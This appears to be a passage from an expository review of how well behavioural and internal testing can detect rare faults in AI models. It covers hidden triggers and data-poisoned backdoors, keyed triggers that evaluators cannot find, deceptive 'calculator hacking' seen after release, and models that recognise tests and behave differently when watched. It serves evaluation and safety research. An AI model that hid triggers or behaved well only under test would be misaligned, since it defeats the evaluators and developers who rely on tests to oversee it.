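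For a model with ten billion weights, this is about twenty billion inputs, a tiny number compared with the 10^100 prompts of 20 tokens. Internal access reduces the number further. A simple network with a 1,000-dimensional input and ten layers of width 1,000 has about ten million weights, so the theorem's number is about twenty million inputs. If the tester can also record the activations at every layer, 1,001 inputs are enough for almost all weights, given a suitable activation function, because the tester sees what goes into and comes out of each layer and can work out each layer's weights separately.

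The theorem applies only to networks that are analytic, which roughly means that they are so smooth that their values on any small region determine their values everywhere. ReLU has a sharp corner and is not analytic. Sarangi and colleagues prove that for any finite set of inputs there are two different ReLU networks, with three neurons each, that agree on all of them. To see how, suppose the tester tries 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. A network could add this bump to its output:

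25 × [ReLU(*x* − 0.41) − 2 ReLU(*x* − 0.45) + ReLU(*x* − 0.49)]

The bump is zero until *x* reaches 0.41, climbs to 1 at 0.45, returns to zero at 0.49 and stays there. None of the eleven tests falls inside it.

Many current language models use smooth activation functions, such as the analytic function SiLU(*x*) = *x* / (1 + exp(−*x*)). This smoothness helps testing less than the theorem suggests. If we replace each ReLU(*y*) in the bump with SiLU(10,000*y*) / 10,000, the new bump still has a height of about 1 at 0.45. At the eleven tested points it is no longer exactly zero, but it is smaller than 10^−40. If the network adds it to an ordinary output such as 5, a computer that keeps 16 significant digits will round it away. The networks with and without the bump would then give identical readings at every tested point, even though their exact outputs differ there.

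The theorem's guarantee therefore depends on infinitely precise measurements. The theorem also does not guarantee that a test made of text would work, because "almost any choice" means almost any choice among all possible lists of numbers, and the lists that correspond to actual tokens are a vanishingly small part of these.

A limit on the size of the weights is more useful in practice, because a narrow, tall bump needs large weights. Sarangi and colleagues use such a limit to prove a weaker result for ReLU networks. If the tester draws enough random inputs, any network that agrees with the target on all of them is probably close to it on average over similar inputs. The number of inputs needed grows slightly faster than the number of weights times the number of layers. But a network can be close on average and badly wrong on one input in a million, so this result does not rule out rare faults.

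### Simplicity and training as assumptions

For a large language model, the usual structural assumption is an informal claim about what kind of network training produces. People often assume that the simplest explanation of a model's behaviour is correct.

Alignment researchers have debated online what this assumption can justify. One example in the debate is a sealed box with a button and a wire that carries current only while someone presses the button. The box may contain an ordinary switch, or it may send a radio signal to a computer elsewhere, which signals back and closes the circuit. The button and the wire behave the same way in both cases, so anyone who concludes that the box contains a switch has assumed that its maker did nothing unnecessary.

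Behavioural tests of the boxes can measure more than the current. The radio signal takes time, so a careful measurement might reveal it, just as Shepard and Metzler inferred mental rotation from response times. Tests in many different conditions, together with facts such as the size of the box, could eliminate many more possibilities. This argument is weaker for language models, because a standard transformer does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each token whatever the text says, so a hidden switch need not slow it down.

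The critics' main objection is that hidden extra structure is exactly what people worry about in advanced AI, so an evaluator who assumes there is none has assumed the conclusion. The simplest machine that matches everything a device does may not be the simplest one that matches what a tester has seen it do. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) notes that systems of different sizes can behave identically if the larger one has internal states that no input reaches or that have no effect on the output. Someone who only wants to predict an unmodified model can safely ignore such states. The states of a combination lock do matter for prediction, because the right four tokens reach them and they change the output. The smallest machine that does everything the device does therefore includes the lock. The smallest machine that does everything the tester has seen leaves it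 out, and the dispute is over whether the device is that machine.

Results that rely on minimal networks have the same limitation. For instance, *Contravariance Theory* (2026) concerns when networks that solve the same hard task must have matching internals, and its strong conclusions apply to minimal solutions.

Suppose we express a preference for simplicity by halving a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. Specifying four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 66 bits, so any particular lock is about 10^20 times less probable than no lock, even before we count the bits that describe the locking mechanism. But there are about 10^20 possible combinations, so when we add up their probabilities, only the mechanism's bits make having some lock less probable than having none. If the mechanism takes 20 bits to describe, the starting probability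 that the model has some lock is about one in a million.

A million failed attempts to open the lock would barely change this figure, because they rule out only one in every 10^14 combinations. The estimate depends almost entirely on the 20 bits, which represent how readily a network acquires a mechanism of this kind. Evidence for that number has to come from how the model was trained, since neither the tests nor a general appeal to simplicity can supply it.

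Training provides some information about a model's structure. Nothing in ordinary training data pushes the weights towards a detector for four arbitrary tokens that never appeared there together, so such a detector is unlikely to arise by accident. This argument fails if someone has tampered with the data, because an attacker can choose any combination of tokens and add examples that train the model to detect it.

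The argument is also weaker for triggers that appear in the training data, such as the mentions of fishing in the experiments by Dubiński and colleagues. A general preference for simple solutions did not prevent the misbehaviour there.

A developer who knows what is in the training data could write a fault domain for a real model by listing the contexts in which the data rewarded unusual behaviour. Evaluators could test every context on the list, which would be far shorter than 10^20 combinations, and draw a justified conclusion about the listed faults. But the developer of a model trained on trillions of tokens might leave something off the list, and passing the tests would not reveal the omission.

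## How rare a behaviour can be and still be measured

A tester who cannot list a model's possible faults can still test random inputs and calculate how likely a rare fault is to appear.

### The arithmetic of random tests

The adding network that fails when its first number is 777,777 gets one pair in a million wrong. A tester who tries ten thousand random pairs has about a 1% chance of seeing a wrong sum (1 − 0.999999^10,000).

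The same reasoning works for any failure. Suppose it occurs on a fraction ε of the inputs, and the tester draws *m* of them independently. Then

P(no failure seen) = (1 − ε)^*m* ≤ e^(−ε*m*)

because 1 − *x* is never greater than e^(−*x*). If the tester accepts a probability η of missing the failure, it is enough to make e^(−ε*m*) no greater than η. Taking logarithms gives

*m* ≥ ln(1/η) / ε

To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure, the tester needs about 3/ε tests, because η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3. For the adding network, that is about 3 million tests.

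| Random sums tested | Chance of seeing at least one wrong sum |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 95% |
| 4,600,000 | 99% |

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the same formula as the minimum number of tests needed. The derivation shows only that this number is sufficient, but the actual minimum is only slightly lower. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 inputs, the formula gives 2,996 tests, when 2,995 would be enough.

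A tester who has run *m* random tests without a failure can rule out failure rates above 3/*m* with 95% confidence. Suppose a model will answer a billion prompts a day and its developer wants to be 95% confident that it will fail less than once a day on average. The developer needs 3 billion tests without a failure, which is three days' worth of real use.

Measuring a failure rate takes more tests than detecting a single failure. The typical error of an estimate, as a share of the true rate, is about one divided by the square root of the number of failures observed. Reducing the error to 10% therefore takes about 100 failures, which would require about 100 million random sums for the adding network.

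A tester who knows that the fault depends only on the first number can instead try each of the million possible first numbers once. This is certain to find the fault and takes a third as many tests as random sampling needs for a 95% chance of finding it.

Testers also have to recognise failures. They can check a sum exactly, but they often rely on another model to judge a language model's answers. In 3 million tests with about three real failures, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would raise about 3,000 false alarms.

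### Failures that are more common in use than in tests

These calculations assume that the tester draws inputs from the same mixture that users will supply. If a firm uses the adding network for its accounts, and half its sums begin with 777,777, the balance of one busy account, then a fault that affects one sum in a million in the tests will affect half the firm's sums. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow and whose owner lives where it snows on most days.

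Srivastava's bounds describe how badly such a difference can mislead an evaluator. They use these symbols:

- ε is the probability that a test input contains the trigger for the harmful behaviour.
- δ is the probability that an input in real use contains it.
- *L* is how much more harm the model does on trigger inputs than on others, on average, with harm scored from 0 to 1.
- *m* is the number of tests.

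The evaluator wants to estimate the deployment risk, which is the average harm per input in real use. Srivastava considers two models that behave identically except on trigger inputs, where only one of them is harmful. If the evaluator draws test inputs at random, then for at least one of the two models the expected error in the estimate is at least

(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*

To see why, suppose that no test input contains the trigger. The evaluator then sees the same evidence from both models and has to report the same estimate for both. Their true risks differ by at least δ*L*, so the errors in the two estimates add up to at least δ*L* and average at least δ*L*/2. The tests all miss the trigger with probability at least (1 − ε)^*m*, and multiplying this probability by the average error gives a bound of this form. Srivastava's proof uses a looser argument and gets δ*L*/4 instead of δ*L*/2.

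For the firm's adding network, ε is 0.000001, δ is 0.5 and *L* is 1, since the faulty network gets every sum that begins with 777,777 wrong and the rest right. After 10,000 tests the bound is 0.125 × 0.99, or about 0.12. No method of analysing the results can guarantee a smaller expected error than this, even though the faulty network gets half of the firm's sums wrong and the sound one gets none wrong. After 3 million tests the bound falls to about 0.006.

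Srivastava notes that the result covers worst-case models and does not show that ordinary training produces them. Like Santos-Grueiro's theorem, the result starts from two models that the tests can hardly distinguish, but it also shows how the evaluator's error shrinks as the tests start to include the trigger.

### A tester who chooses each question

An evaluator may do better by choosing each input in the light of earlier answers. Srivastava's second bound covers this case, using a trigger with no pattern for the evaluator to follow. A function drawn at random gives each possible input a number between 0 and 1, and the trigger inputs are those with numbers below ε. The function comes from a family in which the numbers of earlier inputs reveal nothing about the number of the next. Every new query therefore has the same chance, ε, of hitting the trigger, and *m* queries have a chance of at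 most *m*ε. For at least one model of this kind, the expected error is at least

(ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε)

If ε is one in a million, *L* is 1 and there are 10,000 queries, the bound is about 0.00000025. It is this small because it contains ε where the earlier bound contains δ. A trigger scattered at random over all inputs is, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so the model does little harm either way.

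For a given number of queries, the bound is at most *L*/(16*m*), which it reaches when ε is 1/(2*m*). With 10,000 queries, it never exceeds about six in a million, so an evaluator could get close to the truth by reporting a risk of zero without running any tests. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a combination lock. Someone who guesses that a random combination never opens the lock is almost exactly right about the average, but has learned nothing about the lock.

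Even so, a tiny error can matter when a model has many users. An evaluator who cannot distinguish a failure rate of zero from one in a million cannot tell a developer whether to expect no failures or a thousand in the next billion answers. The bound supports that conclusion, but it does not show that an evaluator who chooses questions well would miss a large risk.

Srivastava also proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that someone with a secret key can make triggers appear often when the model is in use, even though no evaluator without the key can find one in a practical amount of time.

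### How much the view inside contributes

Srivastava contrasts these limits with an evaluator who can look inside the model. This evaluator has a probe that reads from the model's internals whether the trigger is present. The probe correctly recognises a share α₁ of trigger inputs and a share α₀ of the others, and its quality is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1. A perfect probe has a quality of 1, and one that guesses at random has a quality of 0. According to Srivastava, the evaluator can estimate the deployment risk to within a tolerance *r*, with a probability of at most η of missing by more, by collecting

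*m* ≥ (18 / (γ²*r*²)) ln(12/η)

inputs from real use and the same number from the tests. The formula does not contain ε, so the rarity of the trigger in the tests no longer matters.

Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, so γ is 0.8, and the evaluator sets *r* and η at 0.05. The formula then gives about 61,700 inputs of each kind.

But an evaluator with inputs from real use does not need the probe. They could run the model on those inputs, score the harm in each answer and take the average. Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava uses in the proofs, shows that ln(2/η)/(2*r*²) inputs are enough for the same accuracy, or 738 with the same tolerances. Evaluators who draw only from the tests are at a disadvantage mainly because they never see what users type. The theorem removes that disadvantage by giving the evaluator inputs from real use along with the probe.

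The proof also corrects the measured harm for the probe's errors in a way that fails when triggers are rare. If 1% of inputs contain the trigger and the probe is right 90% of the time, the corrected figure includes only about 9% of the extra harm that trigger inputs cause.

Neither calculation is designed for faults like the one in the adding network. That fault's true rate is one in a million, so an estimate of zero would be within 0.05 of it. Under the formula with the probe, estimating the rate to within one in a million would take about 150 trillion inputs, although 3 million random sums would probably reveal the fault. A probe might still help when harm is hard to recognise from the answer alone, but Srivastava's bounds do not measure that benefit.

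### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to test models before release on inputs close to those of real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The researchers used the share of replies with each kind as their forecast of how often it would occur after release.

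The researchers compared these forecasts with what the models did after release. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Across 60 forecasts for three of the releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation usually predicted whether it would rise or fall. For misbehaviours that OpenAI's existing tests also covered, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before.

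The simulation did less well when compared with a very simple forecast that assumed nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, though it was more accurate for 8 of the 11 whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Its worst error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulated setting and the real one, including how the model's tools responded. When they removed those differences, the largest remaining error was a factor of about 2.5.

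The method greatly reduces the gap between δ and ε because the test inputs come from actual use. It also gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested, which matters if models behave differently in tests. However, it assumes that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. If the new model can do something its predecessor could not, the old conversations may never elicit it.

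Because outside evaluators have no access to private conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

Evaluations still cannot reliably detect very rare failures. Williams and colleagues point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million. By the formula for random tests, the chance of seeing it at least once is just under 10%.

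### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

A language model's failures can be rare because few prompts can cause them, or because the prompts that can cause them usually don't. A model asked the same dangerous question 10,000 times might refuse 9,999 times and answer once. A tester who asks once will almost always record a refusal, but the prompt is still riskier than one the model always refuses.

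Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this hidden variation between prompts to forecast failures that no test has produced. For each prompt in a small evaluation, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the probability that one answer shows the behaviour in question. They then look at how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases.

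The method converts each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record values, the highest scores of many different kinds of data follow a simple pattern. If *S* is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores

ln *S* ≈ *a*ψ + *b*

where *a* and *b* are constants. Jones and colleagues estimate these constants from the ten highest scores and extend the line to prompts that are rarer than any in the evaluation.

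This means that the logarithm of the worst prompt's elicitation probability shrinks in size by the same proportion each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−4, and the worst in 1,000 has 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk in size from 4 to 3, or by a quarter. We would then expect an exponent of 2.25 among 10,000 prompts, which is a probability of 0.6%, and about 1.7 among 100,000 prompts, which is a probability of 2%.

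Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of rare behaviour on Anthropic's models, using requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. In most experiments, the researchers measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without sampling responses. Using 100 to 1,000 of the prompts, they forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ones.

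The forecasts reach up to three orders of magnitude beyond the evaluation, but they depend on two assumptions. The first is that the prompts in the evaluation and in use come from the same source, so the method does not cover users who adapt their requests to the model. The second is that the ten highest scores follow the same trend as the failures that come later.

The adding network violates the second assumption. Its elicitation probability is 1 for sums that begin with 777,777 and 0 for the rest. A thousand tests would probably all yield zero, leaving no trend to extrapolate. The method suits a model that comes gradually closer to failing as prompts get worse, but it cannot predict an abrupt switch.

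### Sampling from a copy that fails more often

Estimating a prompt's elicitation probability can take many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each.

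To avoid drawing so many samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for measuring rare events. They make a copy of the model that misbehaves more often, draw answers from the copy, and correct for the difference between the two. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *x*, *q*(*x*) is the probability that the copy does, and *h*(*x*) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, the estimate from *k* answers is

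(1/*k*) Σ (*p*(*xᵢ*) / *q*(*xᵢ*)) *h*(*xᵢ*)

For example, suppose there is only one harmful answer, and the original gives it once in 10,000 times while the copy gives it half the time. About 250 of 500 answers from the copy will be harmful. Each counts for 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated rate for the original is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.0001. With 500 answers from the original, the tester would have only about a 5% chance of seeing the harmful one.

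Angell and colleagues produce the copy by steering the model away from refusing. If they steer too strongly, the copy's answers no longer resemble what the original would give, and the estimate becomes unreliable. To prevent this, they blend the copy's token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original after the first few tokens, and choose the settings using a tenth of the requests. The estimates then matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer, and the method could measure probabilities of around 10^−4 from 500 samples.

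The estimated probability of a harmful answer can depend heavily on how a request is worded. In one experiment, another model rephrased each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rephrasing raised the estimated probability that Llama-3.1-8B would answer harmfully from about one in 8 million to 28%. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore little help in predicting the probability for another, though estimates for 30% of the rephrased requests did predict the highest probability among the rest.

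The method requires the model's weights, a reliable judge of harm and a list of prompts. Ordinary sampling confirms the estimates only down to about 10^−4, since 10,000 answers are too few to check a figure of one in 8 million. As with any importance sampling, if the original model can fail in a way that the copy almost never does, a few hundred answers from the copy will probably not include that failure, and the estimate will be too low with no sign of error.

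This method nevertheless shows that internal access can improve a behavioural measurement in practice. Angell and colleagues estimate a quantity that depends only on outputs, so anyone with enough time could measure it by using the model normally. Changing the activations makes the measurement practical. However, it does not help a tester find a rare prompt, which is the difficulty with the adding network.

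### Climbing towards a rare prompt

Testers often find rare prompts through red teaming, a search for inputs that make a model misbehave. This shows that a failure is possible but not how common it is, because testers favour prompts likely to cause it. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that searches and tracks the probability at the same time, using only the model's inputs and outputs.

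RareTrap draws its prompts from an artificial but exactly specified source. It converts 200 random numbers into 40 tokens, using a small language model's numerical representation of each token. The researchers then measure how severe the behaviour is for each prompt. They studied answers that run on for thousands of tokens and answers that repeat themselves, both of which waste computing time.

The search proceeds in stages. The researchers run 1,000 random prompts, keep the tenth with the most severe results, and produce new prompts by making small changes to the numbers from which those prompts were generated. They accept a change only if the new prompt is at least as severe as the cut-off for that stage. They then keep the most severe tenth of these and repeat the process until enough prompts reach the target. Each stage multiplies the probability by one tenth.

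With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, the target was an answer of 6,000 tokens. The cut-off for the top tenth was 492 tokens in the first stage, 1,022 in the second and 2,243 in the third. In the last group, about 23% of the prompts reached 6,000. The estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.23, or about 0.00023, and the estimate took 3,700 prompts. That many ordinary random prompts would have produced fewer than one such answer on average.

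The 200 evaluations that Eshra and colleagues give as RareTrap's minimum are enough only for behaviours that are not rare, because the method stops after 200 prompts only if at least a tenth of them reach the target. That happened in 16 of 40 tests on open models. Rarer behaviours took between 1,900 and 3,700 prompts. In four cases where the researchers also ran ordinary sampling, the average of five RareTrap estimates fell within the range that ordinary sampling supported. They make no claim about the method's accuracy for much smaller probabilities.

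Eshra and colleagues state that the probabilities describe the artificial source of prompts, not what people type. Replacing the small model that supplies the tokens with another changed some estimates by up to a factor of a hundred. The estimates are useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but they do not predict how often users will encounter the behaviour.

RareTrap also needs partial successes. An answer of 1,000 tokens is a step towards one of 6,000, so keeping the longest answers moves the search in the right direction. The adding network provides no such steps. It handles 777,776 and 777,778 as well as any other number, so ranking sums by how wrong they are doesn't help until one of them begins with 777,777. Moore's combination lock is similar, because it gives no sign when three of the four tokens are correct.

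### Estimating from the weights

All of these methods run the model many times. But the weights determine how often a behaviour occurs for any given mixture of inputs, so it might be possible to calculate the rate from the weights without running the model.

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied a simple version of this problem in language models, estimating how often a model's most likely next token would be one particular rare token on prompts from an artificial source. One group of methods used the model's internals to search for prompts that produced the token, then used importance sampling to correct the estimate for that search. Another group recorded the activations on ordinary prompts, fitted a simple distribution to them, and calculated how much of that distribution would lead to the token. Both approaches beat plain sampling, and the search methods did better, according to *Low probability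 estimation*, a talk on this work.

Hilton works at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which has since made this its main aim. ARC's reason is that a search has to find at least one bad input to reveal the risk, whereas a calculation from the weights could reveal it before anyone has seen an example.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies one input by 3 and the other by 4, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. The total follows a bell curve with standard deviation √(3² + 4²) = 5. The average output is therefore 5/√(2π), or about 1.99, and the total exceeds 25 for about one in 3.5 million pairs of inputs. Both figures can be calculated from the weights and the input distribution, whereas a tester using random inputs would need about 10 million pairs for a 95% chance of seeing a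 total above 25.

In a network with several layers, the activations after the first layer no longer follow bell curves exactly. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that tracks these differences in multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. The algorithm describes the activations at each layer by their averages, how they vary together, and further corrections called cumulants. It calculates how each layer changes these quantities, ending with the network's average output.

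For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions in some cases matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was greater for rare events. The researchers estimated how often an output would cross a high threshold, using as much arithmetic as about 5,700 random samples would take. With that much arithmetic, plain sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,700. Their algorithm had a typical error of under 30% for events about 100 times rarer, or roughly two in a million.

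This is the clearest evidence that knowledge of structure can beat sampling, but the networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs followed a bell curve. The method also lost some of its advantage in deeper networks. ARC reports that it often took longer to run than sampling, because the researchers had not adapted it to run efficiently on their hardware.

Training makes the problem harder in a way that matters for safety. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that the algorithm starts with bell curves and tracks the simplest departures from them, but training can make particular complicated departures important. A detector for four tokens in a row would be one example. ARC proposes giving the algorithm "advice" about which departures to track and updating that advice after every training step, but it has not yet shown how to produce it.

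ARC bases this programme on a conjecture it calls the matching sampling principle. As Wu and colleagues state it, a method that reasons from the mechanism can match or beat any other way of estimating a quantity, if it has a record of how training chose the weights. They call the conjecture bold because it would mean that one could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play a game. It also suggests an answer to Hubinger's open question of how anyone could prove that they understand a model. In ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny trained networks, explaining a model means estimating its average error from its internals, and a good explanation gives an accurate estimate with little computation. ARC does not think that the field is close to fully understanding even these networks, which have fewer than 1,500 weights each.

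Suppose a researcher found the part of the adding network that detects 777,777 and confirmed that it responds only when all six digits of the first number are 7. If the digits are random, each is a 7 one time in ten, so the network must fail on one in a million pairs. The researcher would know this rate exactly without testing any sums. But the calculation covers only the fault the researcher found. To show that the network has no others, the researcher would need an equally reliable account of the rest of it.

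## What happens when a model can tell that it is being tested

The calculations for rare failures assume that a model responds to a test question as it would to the same question from a user. Suppose instead that the adding network gets a sum wrong whenever the input includes a currency sign. The firm that uses it for accounts always types the sign, so the fault affects every sum in real use. The testers never type it, so they would not find the fault however many sums they ran.

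Signs that an input comes from a test can be hard to remove, because testers may add them without noticing. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, whether or not it says so. Santos-Grueiro defines it more broadly, requiring only that the model's behaviour depend on some signal correlated with testing. A model could meet this broader definition by accident, because it relies on some feature that most tests share. A model that behaves well in tests but pursues a different aim elsewhere would also meet it, and the two models would look the same during the tests.

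### Dispositions that vanish when tested

Many philosophers used to define a disposition by what would happen in a trial, so that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. In 1994 C. B. Martin published a counterexample called the electro-fink, a machine that makes a live wire go dead the instant a conductor touches it. Everyone who tests the wire finds it dead, although it is live whenever nobody is testing it. Philosophers call a disposition "finkish" if it disappears when someone tests for it.

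In *Finkish Dispositions*, the philosopher David Lewis (1997) called a disposition finkish if it "would straight away vanish if put to the test". He noted that a fast circuit breaker does nearly the same thing as Martin's machine, because it cuts the current before anyone is electrocuted.

Lewis also imagined a sorcerer who is fond of a certain glass and will make it unbreakable the moment anything strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of fragile glasses from the same production line. Lewis held that exact duplicates have the same dispositions, so the protected glass is fragile too, even though it would not break if struck. He proposed a new definition, under which a glass is fragile if it has some property, which he called a causal basis, that would combine with a blow to break it, provided the glass kept the property long enough. *Minkish Dispositions* argues that this definition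 also has counterexamples.

A model that answers dangerous questions from users but refuses them from testers resembles Martin's wire. However, touching the wire changes it, whereas a model's weights stay the same during a test, and so does its response to each exact input. The tester gets a different response because the tester's prompt contains signs of a test, which make it a different input from the user's. The complete table of inputs and outputs includes both prompts, but the tester has seen the output for only one.

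Someone who suspected the sorcerer could strike another glass from the same production line, but testing a copy of the model would not help, because the mechanism that responds to signs of a test is in the weights, which every copy shares. A tester who sent exactly the input that a user sends would get the same output, apart from the randomness of sampling. The practical question is how closely a test has to resemble real use.

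### How much a test gives away

Santos-Grueiro derives a limit on the difference between behaviour in tests and in real use. Suppose that half of a model's inputs come from each. Let *I* be the information that an input carries about its source, measured in nats. If every input revealed its source with certainty, *I* would be ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, and if inputs from the two sources were indistinguishable, it would be 0. Let *V* be the largest difference between the probabilities that any type of output has in the two settings. Then

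*V* ≤ √(2*I*)

The derivation has three steps:

- **The output reveals no more than the input.** The model can react to the source only through the input it receives. If *J* is the information that the output carries about the source, then *J* ≤ *I*.
- **This information measures how far apart the outputs are.** Let *P* be the distribution of outputs in tests, *Q* the distribution in real use, and *M* the average of the two. Since the sources are equally likely, *J* = ½KL(*P*‖*M*) + ½KL(*Q*‖*M*). Here KL(*P*‖*M*), the sum of *P*(*a*) ln(*P*(*a*)/*M*(*a*)) over all outputs *a*, measures how much *P* differs from *M*.
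- **A large gap needs a lot of information.** By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, KL(*P*‖*M*) is at least 2*d*², where *d* is the largest difference in probability between *P* and *M*. Since *M* lies halfway between *P* and *Q*, *d* is *V*/2, and each KL term is at least *V*²/2. So *V*²/2 ≤ *J* ≤ *I*, which gives the bound.

Santos-Grueiro states the last step without deriving it.

The bound guarantees a gap of less than 1 percentage point only if *I* is below 0.01²/2, or 0.00005 nats. With so little information, even an ideal detector that saw an equal mix of test and real inputs would be right at most 50.5% of the time. If some detector is right 60% of the time, the inputs must carry at least 0.02 nats, about 400 times as much, and the bound then allows a gap of 20 points.

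The actual gap may be much smaller than the bound. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 1% of test prompts and in no real ones. It carries about 0.0035 nats of information about whether a prompt is a test, and the bound then allows a gap of 8 points. But the model can react to the phrase only in the 1% of tests that contain it. A model may also ignore the information. Some of the gap may arise without the model recognising tests, since a model will write different things if testers ask about weapons and users ask about recipes.

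The bound can support behavioural testing. If *I* is small enough, the model must behave almost the same way in tests as in use, whatever its internal structure. But even limiting the gap to 1 percentage point gives weak protection against serious harm, because a model that never misbehaves in tests could still misbehave in 10 million of a billion real answers. For the bound to limit the gap to one in a million, *I* would have to be below 5 × 10^−13 nats.

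Evaluators also can't measure *I* directly. A successful detector gives a lower bound on the information in the inputs, but an unsuccessful one may just have missed the clues. The surest way to make *I* small is to draw tests from real use, as Williams and colleagues did by replaying users' conversations.

### A simulated agent and a small trained model

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a simulated agent that has to reach a goal on a 10-by-10 grid without falling into lava. In the test layouts, guardrails always surround the bridge over the lava. In simulated real use, the lava is the same but the guardrails are there only half the time. A robust agent avoids the lava in both cases. A conditional agent takes the safe route when it detects guardrails and a risky shortcut when it does not. Santos-Grueiro ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting:

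| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Conditional | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The two agents were statistically indistinguishable in the tests. The presence or absence of guardrails provides about 0.22 nats of information about the setting, so the bound would allow a gap of up to 66 points. The conditional agent's gap was 48 points.

Santos-Grueiro specified the agents' rules, so the simulation shows how a clue can hide a difference, but not that training produces agents like this. The difference would also have been easy to find by removing the guardrails from a few layouts, since the conditional agent fails on nearly every layout without them.

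In the other demonstration, Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to give the label "refuse" when its instructions announce an evaluation and "comply" when they announce real use. With the announcements used in training, the model gave the right label for every new request. Santos-Grueiro then reworded the announcements without changing their meaning, and the model gave the right label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, half of which announced an evaluation.

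In two-thirds of these cases, the model gave no valid label. In the other 960 it answered "refuse" 959 times, whichever setting the instructions described. It had apparently learned to respond to particular wording rather than to recognise evaluations in general. Santos-Grueiro presents the perfect score only as proof that such a model can exist, draws no conclusions about deception or the safety of models in use, and notes that real signals would probably be subtler than an explicit announcement. An evaluator who reworded the instructions would soon have noticed something odd about this model, but a model that recognised tests however testers worded them would be a more serious problem.

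### Whether models recognise tests

In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked leading models to sort transcripts into tests and real use, and the models did much better than chance. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) credits that study with introducing the term "evaluation awareness".

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, repeated the exercise with 37 models that have publicly available weights. They scored each model by the probability that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Twenty-four models did better than chance. The best scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for the people in Needham's study. Training a model to follow instructions improved its score more than making it larger did.

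Some of the models were only recognising the format of a prompt. Nayan and colleagues also used prompts in which format and purpose varied separately, so that a real request might be written like a benchmark question. The best score fell to 0.622. Two models fell from 0.676 and 0.644 to about 0.5 because they labelled nearly everything in benchmark format as a test.

An earlier study had suggested that awareness of being tested grows steadily with a model's size. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, compared more sizes within each family of models and found no such pattern. When asked to classify 400 items as tests or real use, the smallest of three Gemma 2 models was right 77% of the time, the middle one 61% and the largest 51%. The models in both studies have at most 32 billion weights, so the results may not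 apply to the strongest commercial models.

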